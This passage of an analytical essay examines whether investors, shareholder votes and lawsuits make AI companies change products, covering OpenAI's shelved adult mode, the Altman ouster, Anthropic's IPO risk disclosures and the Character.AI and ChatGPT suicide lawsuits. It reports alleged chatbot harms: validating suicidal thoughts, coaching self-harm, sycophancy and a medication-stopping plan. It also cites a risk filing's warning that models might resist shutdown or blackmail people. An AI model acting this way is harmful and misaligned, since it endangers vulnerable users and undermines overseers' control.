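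OpenAI had built its models to avoid sexual content, and its engineers found it harder than they had expected to get them to produce it reliably. When they trained models on data that included sexual material, the models also described illegal acts such as bestiality and incest, and this content was hard to filter out. The company was also struggling to block scenes involving children or a lack of consent. It had already limited the first version to text, which a spokeswoman described as "smut rather than pornography".

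Such problems could easily explain the missed launch dates, but they explain OpenAI's statement in late March less well. A company that cannot filter out incest needs better training data or filters, whereas OpenAI said it needed long-term research on emotional attachment, one of the advisers' main worries. However, promising research is also a face-saving way to abandon a difficult project, so the statement is only weak evidence that the objectors influenced the decision.

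The technical problems are also hard to separate from the objections to the product. An age check with a 12% error rate is good enough for some purposes, but it becomes a reason to hold back a product when somebody insists that children must not be able to use it.

The strongest rival explanation is that OpenAI was retreating from side projects. In the same week, it announced that it would close Sora, its video-generation app, which used a lot of computing power for the revenue it brought in. Closing Sora ended a three-year licensing agreement with Disney, which had planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, although no money had changed hands. According to TechSpot, OpenAI said it was shelving adult mode and closing Sora to refocus on other products. Engadget reported that the company wanted to drop "side quests" and concentrate on productivity tools such as coding assistants.

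OpenAI was willing to close Sora, a working product, and lose Disney as an investor, so it hardly needed a revolt to make it shelve a feature that did not yet exist. Critics also blamed Sora for filling the internet with low-value videos, but according to the reports, OpenAI closed it mainly because of its cost. A text-only adult mode would presumably have needed much less computing power than a video generator, so shelving it would have saved mostly engineers' time.

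If this was the main reason, the case would fit the view that pressure on balance favours release. It would also make the decision to shelve the adult mode harder to separate from the investors' objection, because the investors who disliked the mode were asking for more work on business products.

The planned listing may explain some of the investors' caution. Business Today reported that OpenAI could go public as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. That week the company also told investors, in a financial document, that the lawsuits blaming ChatGPT for users' deaths were among the top risks to its business. An erotic chatbot with an unreliable age check would have added another risk. If OpenAI was only waiting for the listing, it might revive the feature afterwards, but nobody can test this while the company is still private.

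The scandal concerned xAI's chatbot Grok, which had produced sexual images of real people, including children. Axios reported that the scandal had "spooked" investors in OpenAI. Technology companies in general were backing away from AI pornography, as one would expect if the scandal mattered. OpenAI's feature would not have made images, but investors worried about the company's reputation may not have expected the public to notice the difference.

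The listing and the scandal therefore help to explain why investors objected to an adult mode that might have made money, more than they offer separate explanations for OpenAI's decision.

OpenAI kept planning to launch adult mode for about two months after its advisers unanimously opposed it, so it did not shelve the feature simply because they objected. It shelved the feature within about two weeks of the Wall Street Journal's report on their opposition, which suggests that publicity may have mattered more than the advice. But OpenAI also decided to close Sora in those two weeks, so the timing fits a change of business strategy equally well.

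Training problems and competing priorities had probably delayed the adult mode already. The objections may have helped make the delay indefinite, because they gave OpenAI reasons to stop that a better filter or a few more engineers would not have removed. How much the objections contributed is unknown. Dated emails or board minutes could show who made the decision and whether investors complained before or after the company chose to refocus.

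The Next Web concluded that pressure from lawsuits, investors and staff was "beginning to function as a corrective mechanism" at OpenAI. This may be true, but the adult mode was an easy test because, by the investors' estimate, OpenAI gave up little by shelving it.

OpenAI also deserves less credit for its timing. It shelved the adult mode before it could hurt anyone, but only after families had claimed that ordinary conversations with ChatGPT had contributed to their relatives' deaths. The adviser who spoke of a "suicide coach" was describing a danger already in the news.

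### Still on hold in December 2026

OpenAI has never said it has given up on the adult mode. Its spokesperson told the Financial Times that the feature was "on hold", and earlier that month the company had repeated that it believed in the idea. In September the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported that the feature still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests (Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026)). No launch had been reported by December, so the correction had lasted a little over eight months.

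Meanwhile, pressure over children's safety has increased. In October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. In November the company introduced new tools against child sexual abuse material, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*. Launching an erotic chatbot under this pressure would be difficult to defend.

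Other changes could make the adult mode easier to launch later. In August OpenAI released a separate version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. If the company can reliably direct teenagers to that version, it will have a better answer to the worry about minors. It would still have to address the advisers' other objection, that adults might become dependent on the chatbot too.

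## Whether investors restrain releases or hasten them

As far as is publicly known, the investors who doubted ChatGPT's adult mode did little more than ask why OpenAI wanted to build it. Investors have stronger tools, including conditions on their money and the power to replace directors. In the best-known cases at AI companies, they used these tools to protect their ownership rights or the company's growth, not to make a particular product safer.

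### What investors can do

| Tool | Private company, such as OpenAI | Listed company, such as Alphabet or Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Private persuasion | Large investors can question managers, often with confidential figures in hand | Large shareholders can meet managers, but may learn little that the public doesn't know |
| Conditions on funding | Strongest when the company needs new money | Mainly for lenders and buyers of large blocks of new shares |
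| Shareholder proposals | No regular equivalent | Open to anyone who has held enough shares for long enough |
| Selling | Often needs the company's consent | Takes seconds |
| Replacing directors | Depends on contracts; at OpenAI, the Foundation decides | Needs a majority of votes, which founders may hold |
| Suing | Possible, but evidence is hard to get | Possible, and easier when the company has misled the market |

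The easiest way for investors to influence a company is to talk to its managers privately. This can work before a launch, when managers can still change their plans without embarrassment, but it is the hardest method to study because neither side usually publishes what they said. In the United States, a listed company must not give selected investors important information that it withholds from everyone else, so its shareholders may hear about a risky product only when it reaches the news.

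Conditions on funding can force large changes. In October 2024, investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on terms that let them ask for it back if the company did not become a more conventional business within two years. In 2025, SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI restructured that October. An investor could use a similar clause to require independent tests before a launch, but these two conditions concerned ownership and returns.

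Some investors also profit directly when an AI company grows, because they are its suppliers. When Anthropic went public, the chip companies AMD, Broadcom, Nvidia and TSMC joined Alphabet and Microsoft in buying another $26 billion of its shares privately, according to The Tech Portal. Google and Amazon each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic. Thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* notes that their shares carry no votes, and quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud computing and $110 billion on Amazon's. These suppliers are unlikely to want Anthropic to need less computing power. But Google and Amazon also sell their own AI models, so a delay at Anthropic would benefit them in some ways.

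Ordinary shareholders cannot replace Anthropic's directors because they cannot outvote its founders or its trust. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that the seven founders each have one vote on how to use their special share, so any four can decide. Employees have more say than investors in one respect, since by thezvi's reading they and the founders can together overrule the trust.

Shareholders can also sue directors for failing to watch for danger. In 2015, contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell, a privately owned Texas company, caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Four years later, Delaware's highest court let a shareholder sue the directors, who had no system for keeping the board informed about food safety. Shareholders in an AI company could try the same argument after a dangerous release. Such a suit would come after the harm, but fear of one might persuade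 other boards to ask about safety earlier.

### What selling and voting can change

An investor who dislikes a company's products can sell its shares in the hope of hurting it. In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) estimated how much such sales affect a company.

When investors sell their shares, the price must fall a little to attract buyers. At a lower price, the company has to offer investors a higher return when it raises money, which economists call a higher cost of capital. As a result, some projects that used to be worth doing no longer are.

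Berk and van Binsbergen estimated the size of this effect from the fraction of all invested money held by socially conscious investors, the fraction of companies they avoid, and how closely the avoided companies' stocks move with the rest of the market. If the avoided stocks move with the others, other investors will buy them in place of other stocks for a very small discount.

In the United States, socially conscious investors held less than 2% of stock market wealth and avoided about a quarter of companies, whose shares moved very closely with the others. For these reasons, avoiding them raised the cost of capital by only 0.0044 percentage points.

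Suppose, for example, that investors want a return of 10% a year from an AI company that is considering a new model costing $1 billion. The company will build the model if it expects a profit of at least $100 million a year. If socially conscious investors sell their shares, the remaining investors want 10.0044%, so the model has to earn only $44,000 more a year. The sale would therefore stop the project only if the company expected a yearly profit between $100 million and $100.044 million.

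Berk and van Binsbergen calculated that socially conscious investors would need to own more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect. They also found that share prices hardly moved when companies joined or left an index that a large ethical fund follows.

A boycott of a few AI developers would differ from a boycott of a broad collection of shares. Anthropic's shares are harder to replace with similar ones, so buyers might demand a larger discount. But a few companies make up less of the market, so other investors would have less stock to buy.

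The argument also assumes that if one investor refuses to fund a profitable project, plenty of others will. This is less certain for the leading AI companies, which seek tens of billions of dollars at a time. If a few large investors refused to buy new shares, a company could struggle to replace the money, whereas selling existing shares takes no money from the company.

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2020), in *Exit vs. Voice*, compared selling shares with voting them. In their model, companies can be clean or polluting, and some people are "socially responsible", meaning they give at least a little weight to everyone's welfare in their decisions. If 10% of investors sell their shares in polluters, fewer than 10% of companies become clean, because the lower price attracts selfish buyers. If people are as responsible as experiments suggest, nobody sells unless the pollution is extremely harmful.

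Voting works better in the model because each shareholder bears only her share of a decision's cost. Suppose that a company can prevent $100 million of harm by spending $60 million, for a net public benefit of $40 million. A shareholder who owns one hundred-thousandth of the company would lose $600. If she values a dollar of public benefit at one cent of her own money, the $40 million benefit is worth $400,000 to her, so she votes for the change. A shareholder with the same values who owns 10% would lose $6 million, so she votes against it.

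*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) concludes that voting produces the best outcome for society if most investors are even slightly socially responsible. If most are purely selfish, selling shares is more effective than voting, but neither generally produces the best outcome.

The leading AI companies fit the assumptions badly. In the model, small shareholders with a wide range of investments have the best incentives, but founders with very large holdings have much of the voting power at these companies. Broccardo and colleagues mention Mark Zuckerberg's majority at Facebook as a case where voting cannot work. Each of Anthropic's founders holds more than 240 million shares, according to Financial Express. At the offer price of $83, a delay that lowered the share price by 1% would cost each of them about $200 million on paper. To accept that loss, they would have to care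 much more about public welfare than a small shareholder would, and they say they do.

Small shareholders may care about the cost of a slowdown too. In *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, The New Republic noted that AI shares had produced nearly three quarters of the year's gains in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Someone who owns the whole index would barely notice a delay at one developer, but might lose a lot if every developer slowed down.

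The model also assumes that shareholders know what harm a product will do. A fund can investigate on their behalf, as Broccardo and colleagues suggest, but a factory's pollution is easier to measure than the danger of an AI system that nobody outside the company has used. Selling shares has one advantage that the model leaves out, which is that a public campaign can change what other people think is acceptable.

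### AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft

A shareholder of a listed US company can put a proposal to its annual meeting after owning $25,000 of its shares for a year, or $2,000 for three years. The vote is usually advisory, so the board may ignore a proposal even if a majority supports it. Companies can also leave out proposals that interfere with ordinary business. Campaigners therefore tend to ask for a report on a risk instead of demanding that the company change or cancel a product.

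Microsoft has no controlling founder, so its shareholder votes are a better guide to what investors want than those at Meta or Alphabet. In December 2023, about 21% of votes supported a proposal for a report on the dangers of misinformation from AI. A year later, about 36% supported one for a report on how Microsoft obtained the data for training its models. Both proposals failed, though 36% is a lot for a proposal that management opposed.

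In 2025, shareholders of Alphabet, Amazon and Meta rejected proposals for more reporting on how the companies use data for AI, and Microsoft's shareholders rejected every outside proposal at their December meeting. These proposals mostly dealt with privacy, copyright and bias, and none would have obliged a company to hold back a dangerous model.

Zuckerberg controls roughly 61% of the votes at Meta, so a shareholder proposal he opposes cannot get more than 39%. If one received 20%, about half of the votes outside his control would have supported it, yet Meta could truthfully announce that four fifths of the votes were against it. Page and Brin have almost the same protection at Alphabet. Jeff Bezos does not have this kind of control at Amazon, so a proposal's defeat there is better evidence of what the other shareholders want.

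A company can respond to a shareholder proposal that fails, but the vote on misinformation probably did not cause Microsoft to publish its first annual report on responsible AI. The report came out in May 2024, five months after the vote, but Microsoft had promised it to the US government in July 2023. Publishing a report also does not in itself correct a product decision.

Companies can now keep shareholder proposals off the ballot more easily. In November 2025 the US securities regulator said it would stop giving its opinion on most disputes over which proposals a company could exclude. Until then, companies had usually asked for its agreement before excluding one. Under the new policy, a shareholder who objects may have to go to court to get a vote that is only advisory.

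### How investors and staff brought back Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took over temporarily.

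The investors had no vote, because the nonprofit board controlled the business. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but learned of Altman's removal only shortly before the public did. It and other investors began to press for his return. One of them, Thrive Capital, had been preparing to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, so many employees stood to lose a lot of money if the company collapsed.

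Talks over the weekend failed, and late on Sunday the board appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch, as the next temporary chief executive. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

On Monday, OpenAI's employees published a letter calling on the board to reinstate Altman and resign. They wrote that they might otherwise join him at Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everyone. About 95% of the roughly 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

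Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave believable, because they could go together and continue their work. Microsoft could also keep much of what it had paid for even if OpenAI collapsed. The board still had the legal right to refuse, but it would have been left running a company with hardly any staff. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman's return. D'Angelo stayed on a new board with Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, while Sutskever, McCauley and Toner lost their seats. Microsoft got a non-voting seat, which it gave up the following year.

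The investors and nearly all the staff had backed the chief executive against the board, which alone had the authority to remove him. They had no vote on the board, but they won by threatening to take away the people who made the company valuable.

It is less clear what any of them thought about safety. The board had not tried to stop a product, so nobody had to choose between a cautious release and a fast one. Employees may have signed out of loyalty to Altman, to protect their shares, because the board would not explain its decision, or because their colleagues had signed.

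A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal came from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner, however, connected the loss of trust to safety. She said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures, which made it almost impossible to know whether they were working. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, former directors also testified that Altman had misled them, Fortune (2026) reported. Musk lost the case in May 2026.

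If Toner is right, the dispute was partly about safety, though not about any particular product. The outcome also affects later product decisions. OpenAI's directors can still overrule the chief executive on a release, but they know that most of the directors who fired him in 2023 lost their seats.

Fortune reported on a paper by the Harvard legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter about companies that appoint people to guard their mission and let them override investors. By Fortune's count, only three companies have tried this. One attempt failed badly, OpenAI's broke down in 2023, and the third is Anthropic's.

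### Fundraising after a scandal

If investors punished unsafe products, AI companies would find it harder to raise money after a scandal. An early test came on 6 January 2026, when xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, $5 billion more than it had sought. At the time, governments were condemning its chatbot Grok for producing sexual images of real people. The investors included Nvidia, the fund manager Fidelity and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund.

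The case is weaker evidence than its timing suggests. The scandal had begun only about two weeks before the announcement, and investors usually agree the terms of such a large deal well in advance, so they may have decided to invest before they heard about the images. They did not publicly withdraw, but contracts may have made that difficult.

Investors had more time, five months, to consider any objections to Grok before SpaceX, which had bought xAI, went public in June. They still paid $135 a share, and trading opened at $150. Moran reported that the company raised $85.7 billion in total after the banks exercised their option to buy extra shares. But investors may have been attracted mostly by the rockets and satellites, so we cannot tell from the sale what they would have paid for xAI alone.

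Investors held back from funding OpenAI in late 2026. In September, two months after the company's models had broken into Hugging Face, Bloomberg reported that it was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. By early December it was seeking $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and had found only $11 billion, according to *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), a summary of American reports by the Turkish broadcaster NTV.

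The reports point to disappointing sales, rather than unsafe conduct, as the reason for investors' hesitation. OpenAI's revenue had hardly grown since September and was about 20% below its internal target, partly because its newest model, GPT-6.2, had attracted less interest than expected. The company was also on course to use up $45 billion in cash during the year, about 80% more than it had forecast in February. Those figures were reason enough to hesitate, regardless of what investors knew about Hugging Face. Investors had not abandoned the company, since even the lower valuation was nearly 50% above the $852 billion that CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* gave in June.

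OpenAI's response suggests that its managers thought they had to address worries about revenue. Brockman told employees in a memo that the company would face closer scrutiny of its business results once it was public. He wanted most projects to produce results within about six months, and management asked staff to put short-term revenue ahead of attracting more users. OpenAI had told investors that its revenue could triple to about $105 billion in 2027.

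A six-month deadline makes it harder to justify a long delay to a profitable model, which is the kind of delay the most serious safety objections would require. The deadline does not make a release unsafe, and it might even lead OpenAI to cancel risky experiments that bring in no money, as it did with the adult mode. The memo is better evidence of how investors affect products than the failed fundraising, because it records an instruction to the people who build those products.

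### What Anthropic told the people buying its shares

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must tell investors what could go wrong, which they would otherwise have to learn from managers or the news. These warnings also protect the company, because shareholders who lose money have a weaker case if they were warned, so companies tend to list many risks.

OpenAI's list is still secret, because the company filed its papers confidentially. Anthropic published its papers on 26 October.

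Anthropic's IPO filing describes risks on 93 of its 335 pages. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* compares this with SpaceX's filing, which had 38 pages of risks out of more than 250. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that models might resist being shut down or blackmail people to stay in operation. Jay Ritter, who studies share listings, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common.

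NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told investors it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it might fail to recognise abilities it should restrict. The New Republic quotes a further warning that some abilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed". The company might then have to withdraw, retrain or change the model "at significant expense". Anthropic also warned that new models could arrive faster than it could evaluate them.

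These passages give shareholders a basis for asking about testing but no way to insist on an answer. In the same papers, Anthropic explained that its structure would limit the influence of both large and small investors on its decisions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

Investors seem to have accepted the bargain, since the warnings of catastrophe and the lack of votes did not prevent a record sale. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because a public benefit corporation must weigh other interests against theirs. But Anthropic sold its shares for $83, above the $70 to $78 range it had set eight days earlier, and the price rose by more than a third on the first day. There may still have been a discount, since nobody knows what investors would have paid for the same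 business without the trust.

Anthropic's computing commitments gave it a reason to keep releasing models, whatever its shareholders thought about safety. It warned investors that slow growth could leave it short of cash or in breach of its financing agreements, because many of its costs are fixed while its customers pay mostly by usage.

On the other hand, the listing gave the company more money to cover a delay. It expected to receive about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times. Together with the cash and short-term investments it already held, that is about three times the $69.8 billion in computing and other commitments that fall due within 12 months. It also has wages and other bills to pay, and its commitments continue for years, but it could probably afford to delay one model by several months.

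Amodei promised on the day of the listing that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. But thezvi reads the listing papers as more guarded. He concludes that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. If he is right, the extra cash makes a delay possible but not likely, and a shareholder who wanted one would have to persuade four of the founders.

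## Whether lawsuits change products before or after harm

People can sue an AI company without owning shares or having a vote in it, but usually only after an injury. The threat of a lawsuit may prevent the first injury by making the company more careful, and if someone does sue, the case may protect later users by making the company change its product.

### When a precaution pays for itself

Suppose that a safeguard costs *C* and would prevent harm worth *H*. Let *p* be the chance that a victim sues and wins full compensation. Without the safeguard, the company can expect to pay *p* × *H* in damages. If it cares only about money, it will buy the safeguard when

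*C* < *p* × *H*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *H*.

Alder, the fictional AI company, could spend $40 million on a safeguard that would prevent 20 harms of $10 million each, or $200 million in total. The safeguard is worth having, but it pays for itself only if at least four of the 20 victims would otherwise recover damages. If Alder expects only two to win, it will save $40 million by skipping the safeguard and pay $20 million in damages.

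The share of victims who must win also depends on when Alder pays, how much of the bill it covers itself, and how courts set the damages.

| Change to the example | Most that Alder pays, in today's money | Chance of winning that makes the safeguard pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | 20% |
| Victims wait five years, while Alder earns 10% a year on the money | $124 million | 32% |
| An insurer pays three quarters of each claim and charges the same whether or not Alder is careful | $50 million | 80% |
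| Alder owns only $100 million, and one ruling decides all 20 claims | $100 million | 40% |
| Courts double the damages as a punishment | $400 million | 10% |

Delay is a problem in the cases against OpenAI. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the California litigation could last for years.

Insurance weakens deterrence only if the premium ignores how careful the company is. An insurer that charged less for safer models would restore the incentive to be careful, as Weil hopes. But insurers need past claims to set such prices, and there are few involving AI. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims because insurers were reluctant to provide full coverage.

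If the same $200 million of harm were spread across 2 million people, each would lose $100, and hardly anyone would hire a lawyer. A class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone affected, can solve this problem if the court allows it. Harms with several possible causes are even harder to sue over. A family that blames a chatbot for a suicide has to show that the chatbot contributed to it, and the company can point to illness, other people or the victim's own choices.

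The calculation leaves out legal fees and bad publicity, which can make a claim expensive even if the victim loses. It also assumes that executives know the odds, but they could only guess at them before anyone had sued over a chatbot. Executives learn from the first serious lawsuit that victims will sue, and from the first ruling whether a court will consider such claims. This is one reason to expect companies to correct their products after a lawsuit, even when the prospect of one had little effect.

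### Evidence from other industries

George Eads and Peter Reuter interviewed large American manufacturers for *Designing Safer Products* (1983). They found that product liability influenced design more than other outside pressures did, but gave engineers little guidance beyond a general warning to be careful or be sued.

Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared manufacturing industries in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993). Companies with higher liability costs generally did more research on their products, but they did less when the costs became very high. This is consistent with deterrence, though research can make a product more profitable as well as safer.

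Medicine provides a more direct test, because some American states have limited the damages that injured patients can claim. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black studied five of these states in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022) and found that avoidable hospital injuries gradually became more common there than in states that had not introduced a limit. The study suggests that the threat of lawsuits had made hospitals safer, though hospitals treat patients individually, while AI companies sell the same product to millions of people.

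Other studies provide evidence against deterrence. Until 1994, American makers of small aircraft could face lawsuits over planes they had sold decades earlier. Congress then ended most of their liability for planes more than 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that a plane was less likely to have an accident once it passed that age. Pilots and owners apparently took more care when they could no longer count on compensation from the manufacturer.

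Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd reported a similar pattern at the state level in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (2007). Several kinds of limits on lawsuits were associated with fewer accidental deaths, perhaps because medicines, doctors and safety equipment became cheaper or easier to get. One kind was associated with more deaths.

The aircraft finding probably applies poorly to chatbots, because a pilot knows that flying is dangerous and can inspect the plane, whereas a lonely 14-year-old may not see any danger in a conversation. The finding applies better to a business that uses an AI model to write software and could test the code itself.

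In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell reviewed research on aircraft, cars and vaccines and found no evidence that liability had made them measurably safer. They argued that regulation and the fear of losing customers already make companies careful about widely sold products. They also estimated that each dollar of compensation costs about a dollar in legal and administrative expenses.

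Their argument is strongest for products that regulators inspect before sale. In the United States, no regulator has to approve a general-purpose chatbot before its launch, which leaves more safety problems for lawsuits to correct. Customers may also know less about a chatbot's dangers than about a car's.

Social media companies offer the nearest comparison, and juries have only recently begun to decide cases against them. In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and California found companies liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). The California jury awarded $6 million against Meta and YouTube (Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*). Either company could easily pay that, but thousands of other claims are pending, and a thousand similar verdicts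 would total $6 billion. In August, after social media had been popular with teenagers for well over a decade, Meta settled with American states over teenagers' use of its services.

### The death of Sewell Setzer and Character.AI's ban

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play invented or famous characters. Sewell Setzer III, a boy in Florida, began using it in April 2023 and became deeply attached to a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. Some of their conversations were sexual, and he told it about his suicidal thoughts. He died by suicide on 28 February 2024, aged 14, moments after his last exchange with it.

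His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind the service, on 22 October 2024. She also sued its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had recently rehired both men and bought a licence to the company's technology. Garcia alleged that the company had negligently designed a dangerous product and failed to warn parents about it. Her lawyers later described the case, in papers filed with San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), as the first wrongful death suit in the United States against an AI company.

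On the day Megan Garcia sued over her son's suicide, Character.AI announced that it would direct users who mentioned suicide to a helpline, notify all users after an hour of chatting, and make its models less likely to show minors sensitive content. In December 2024, days after two Texas families sued, the company announced a separate model for teenagers. These were real corrections, but teenagers could still talk to the characters for hours.

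Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss Garcia's case. It argued that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech, as it does films and video games, and that users have a right to receive that output. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product where her complaint concerned its design, such as the lack of an effective age check, rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

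Conway dismissed one claim and let most of the others proceed. Character Technologies could raise its free speech defense again once the parties had gathered evidence, but the ruling made a trial much more likely, which raised the chance that the company would have to pay.

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It first limited them to two hours a day and completed the ban on 25 November. They could still use other features, such as making videos and stories with the characters.

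| Event | Date | Days after the death |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia sues, and Character.AI announces its first safeguards | 22 October 2024 | 237 |
| Judge Conway allows most of the case to proceed | 21 May 2025 | 448 |
| The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, orders seven companies to explain how they protect minors | 11 September 2025 | 561 |
| Senators propose banning AI companions for minors | 28 October 2025 | 608 |
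| Character.AI announces its ban | 29 October 2025 | 609 |
| The ban is complete | 25 November 2025 | 636 |
| The families and companies disclose a settlement | 7 January 2026 | 679 |

Character.AI's complete ban came about 21 months after Setzer's death and 13 months after the lawsuit. That delay suggests the lawsuit alone was not enough to bring about the ban. In its announcement, the company cited recent news reports and questions from regulators, and did not mention the families who were suing it.

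The Senate bill came a day before the announcement, too late to have prompted the plan, though the company may have known it was coming. The FTC's order came seven weeks before the ban and is a more plausible cause. In September, more families sued, including the parents of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado who also died by suicide. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October.

These pressures are hard to separate from Garcia's lawsuit because it helped create some of them. Her complaint made her son's conversations national news, and she testified to a Senate committee in September 2025. The regulators might have acted without her, but they would have had less evidence. The lawsuit most likely produced modest safeguards directly and contributed to the ban through the press, Congress and the FTC.

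Character.AI also had relatively little to lose from the ban. It said that fewer than a tenth of its users were under 18, although some teenagers presumably gave a false age. This fits the view that companies yield when a harm is visible and they have little to lose by yielding.

In January 2026, Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the settlement obliges Character.AI to keep its ban. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no higher court decided whether Conway was right about speech.

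### The Raine case and the suits that followed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. They allege that GPT-4o, the model he used, made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family, according to their law firm, Edelson PC (2026).

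The family of a teenager who died by suicide sued OpenAI for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which can make a company liable for a defective product even if it was careful. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported that the family also alleged OpenAI had the technology to block dangerous conversations and used it when people asked for copyrighted material, but not when they talked about harming themselves.

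OpenAI denied responsibility. It argued that, to the extent the death had a cause, Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT had contributed to it (Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*). It also said ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve. It introduced parental controls on 29 September, 34 days after the lawsuit and 171 days after the death. Parents who link their account to their child's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off some features and receive an alert if the child seems to be in acute distress. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages to restrict minors' accounts, though its software got many of the ages wrong. In August it released a separate version for teenagers.

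The speed of OpenAI's first changes suggests that litigation influenced them more than it influenced Character.AI's ban. But the FTC had also questioned OpenAI, and the case was in the news throughout. On 16 September, Sam Altman described the plan to estimate users' ages hours before Raine's father testified to the Senate. OpenAI moved faster than Character.AI partly because it conceded less and still let teenagers have open-ended conversations with ChatGPT.

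OpenAI's treatment of GPT-4o also shows that customers can lead a company to reverse a correction. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but restored it for paying users within days because many of them missed it. It withdrew the model from the app again on 13 February 2026. Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, had died the day before. Her parents allege that GPT-4o drew up a plan for her to stop taking her medication (IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*). OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and noted that it had discontinued the model.

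Whether the new protections work is uncertain. Common Sense Media, an organisation that rates media for families, tested ChatGPT's version for teenagers with more than 200 messages that called for a crisis response. It offered no helpline or other source of help in a quarter of the tests, according to Oregon's complaint against OpenAI, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026). That is a high failure rate for a safeguard against suicide, but it does not show whether the new version is safer than the old one.

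Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide on 22 April 2026, almost seven months after OpenAI introduced parental controls. His parents allege that 23 days before his death he asked ChatGPT about ending his life and that nobody alerted them, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). Alerts go only to parents who have linked their accounts, so the safeguard may have failed or the family may not have been using it. The parents want the court to restrict children's access until an independent party verifies that ChatGPT is safe.

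By December 2026, no jury was reported to have decided any of the cases over deaths linked to ChatGPT. In February, a judge in San Francisco had agreed to bring 12 California lawsuits together under one judge, and put them on hold until that judge was appointed. OpenAI supported the plan, but it was opposed by the Raines, who had sued first and now had to wait for the others.

By July there were about two dozen lawsuits, and the families' lawyers expected at least 50. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman, who now oversees the California cases, approved a team of lawyers to lead them, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The families argue that OpenAI chose features that make people dependent, including a memory for intimate details, human-like mannerisms and excessive agreement with the user.

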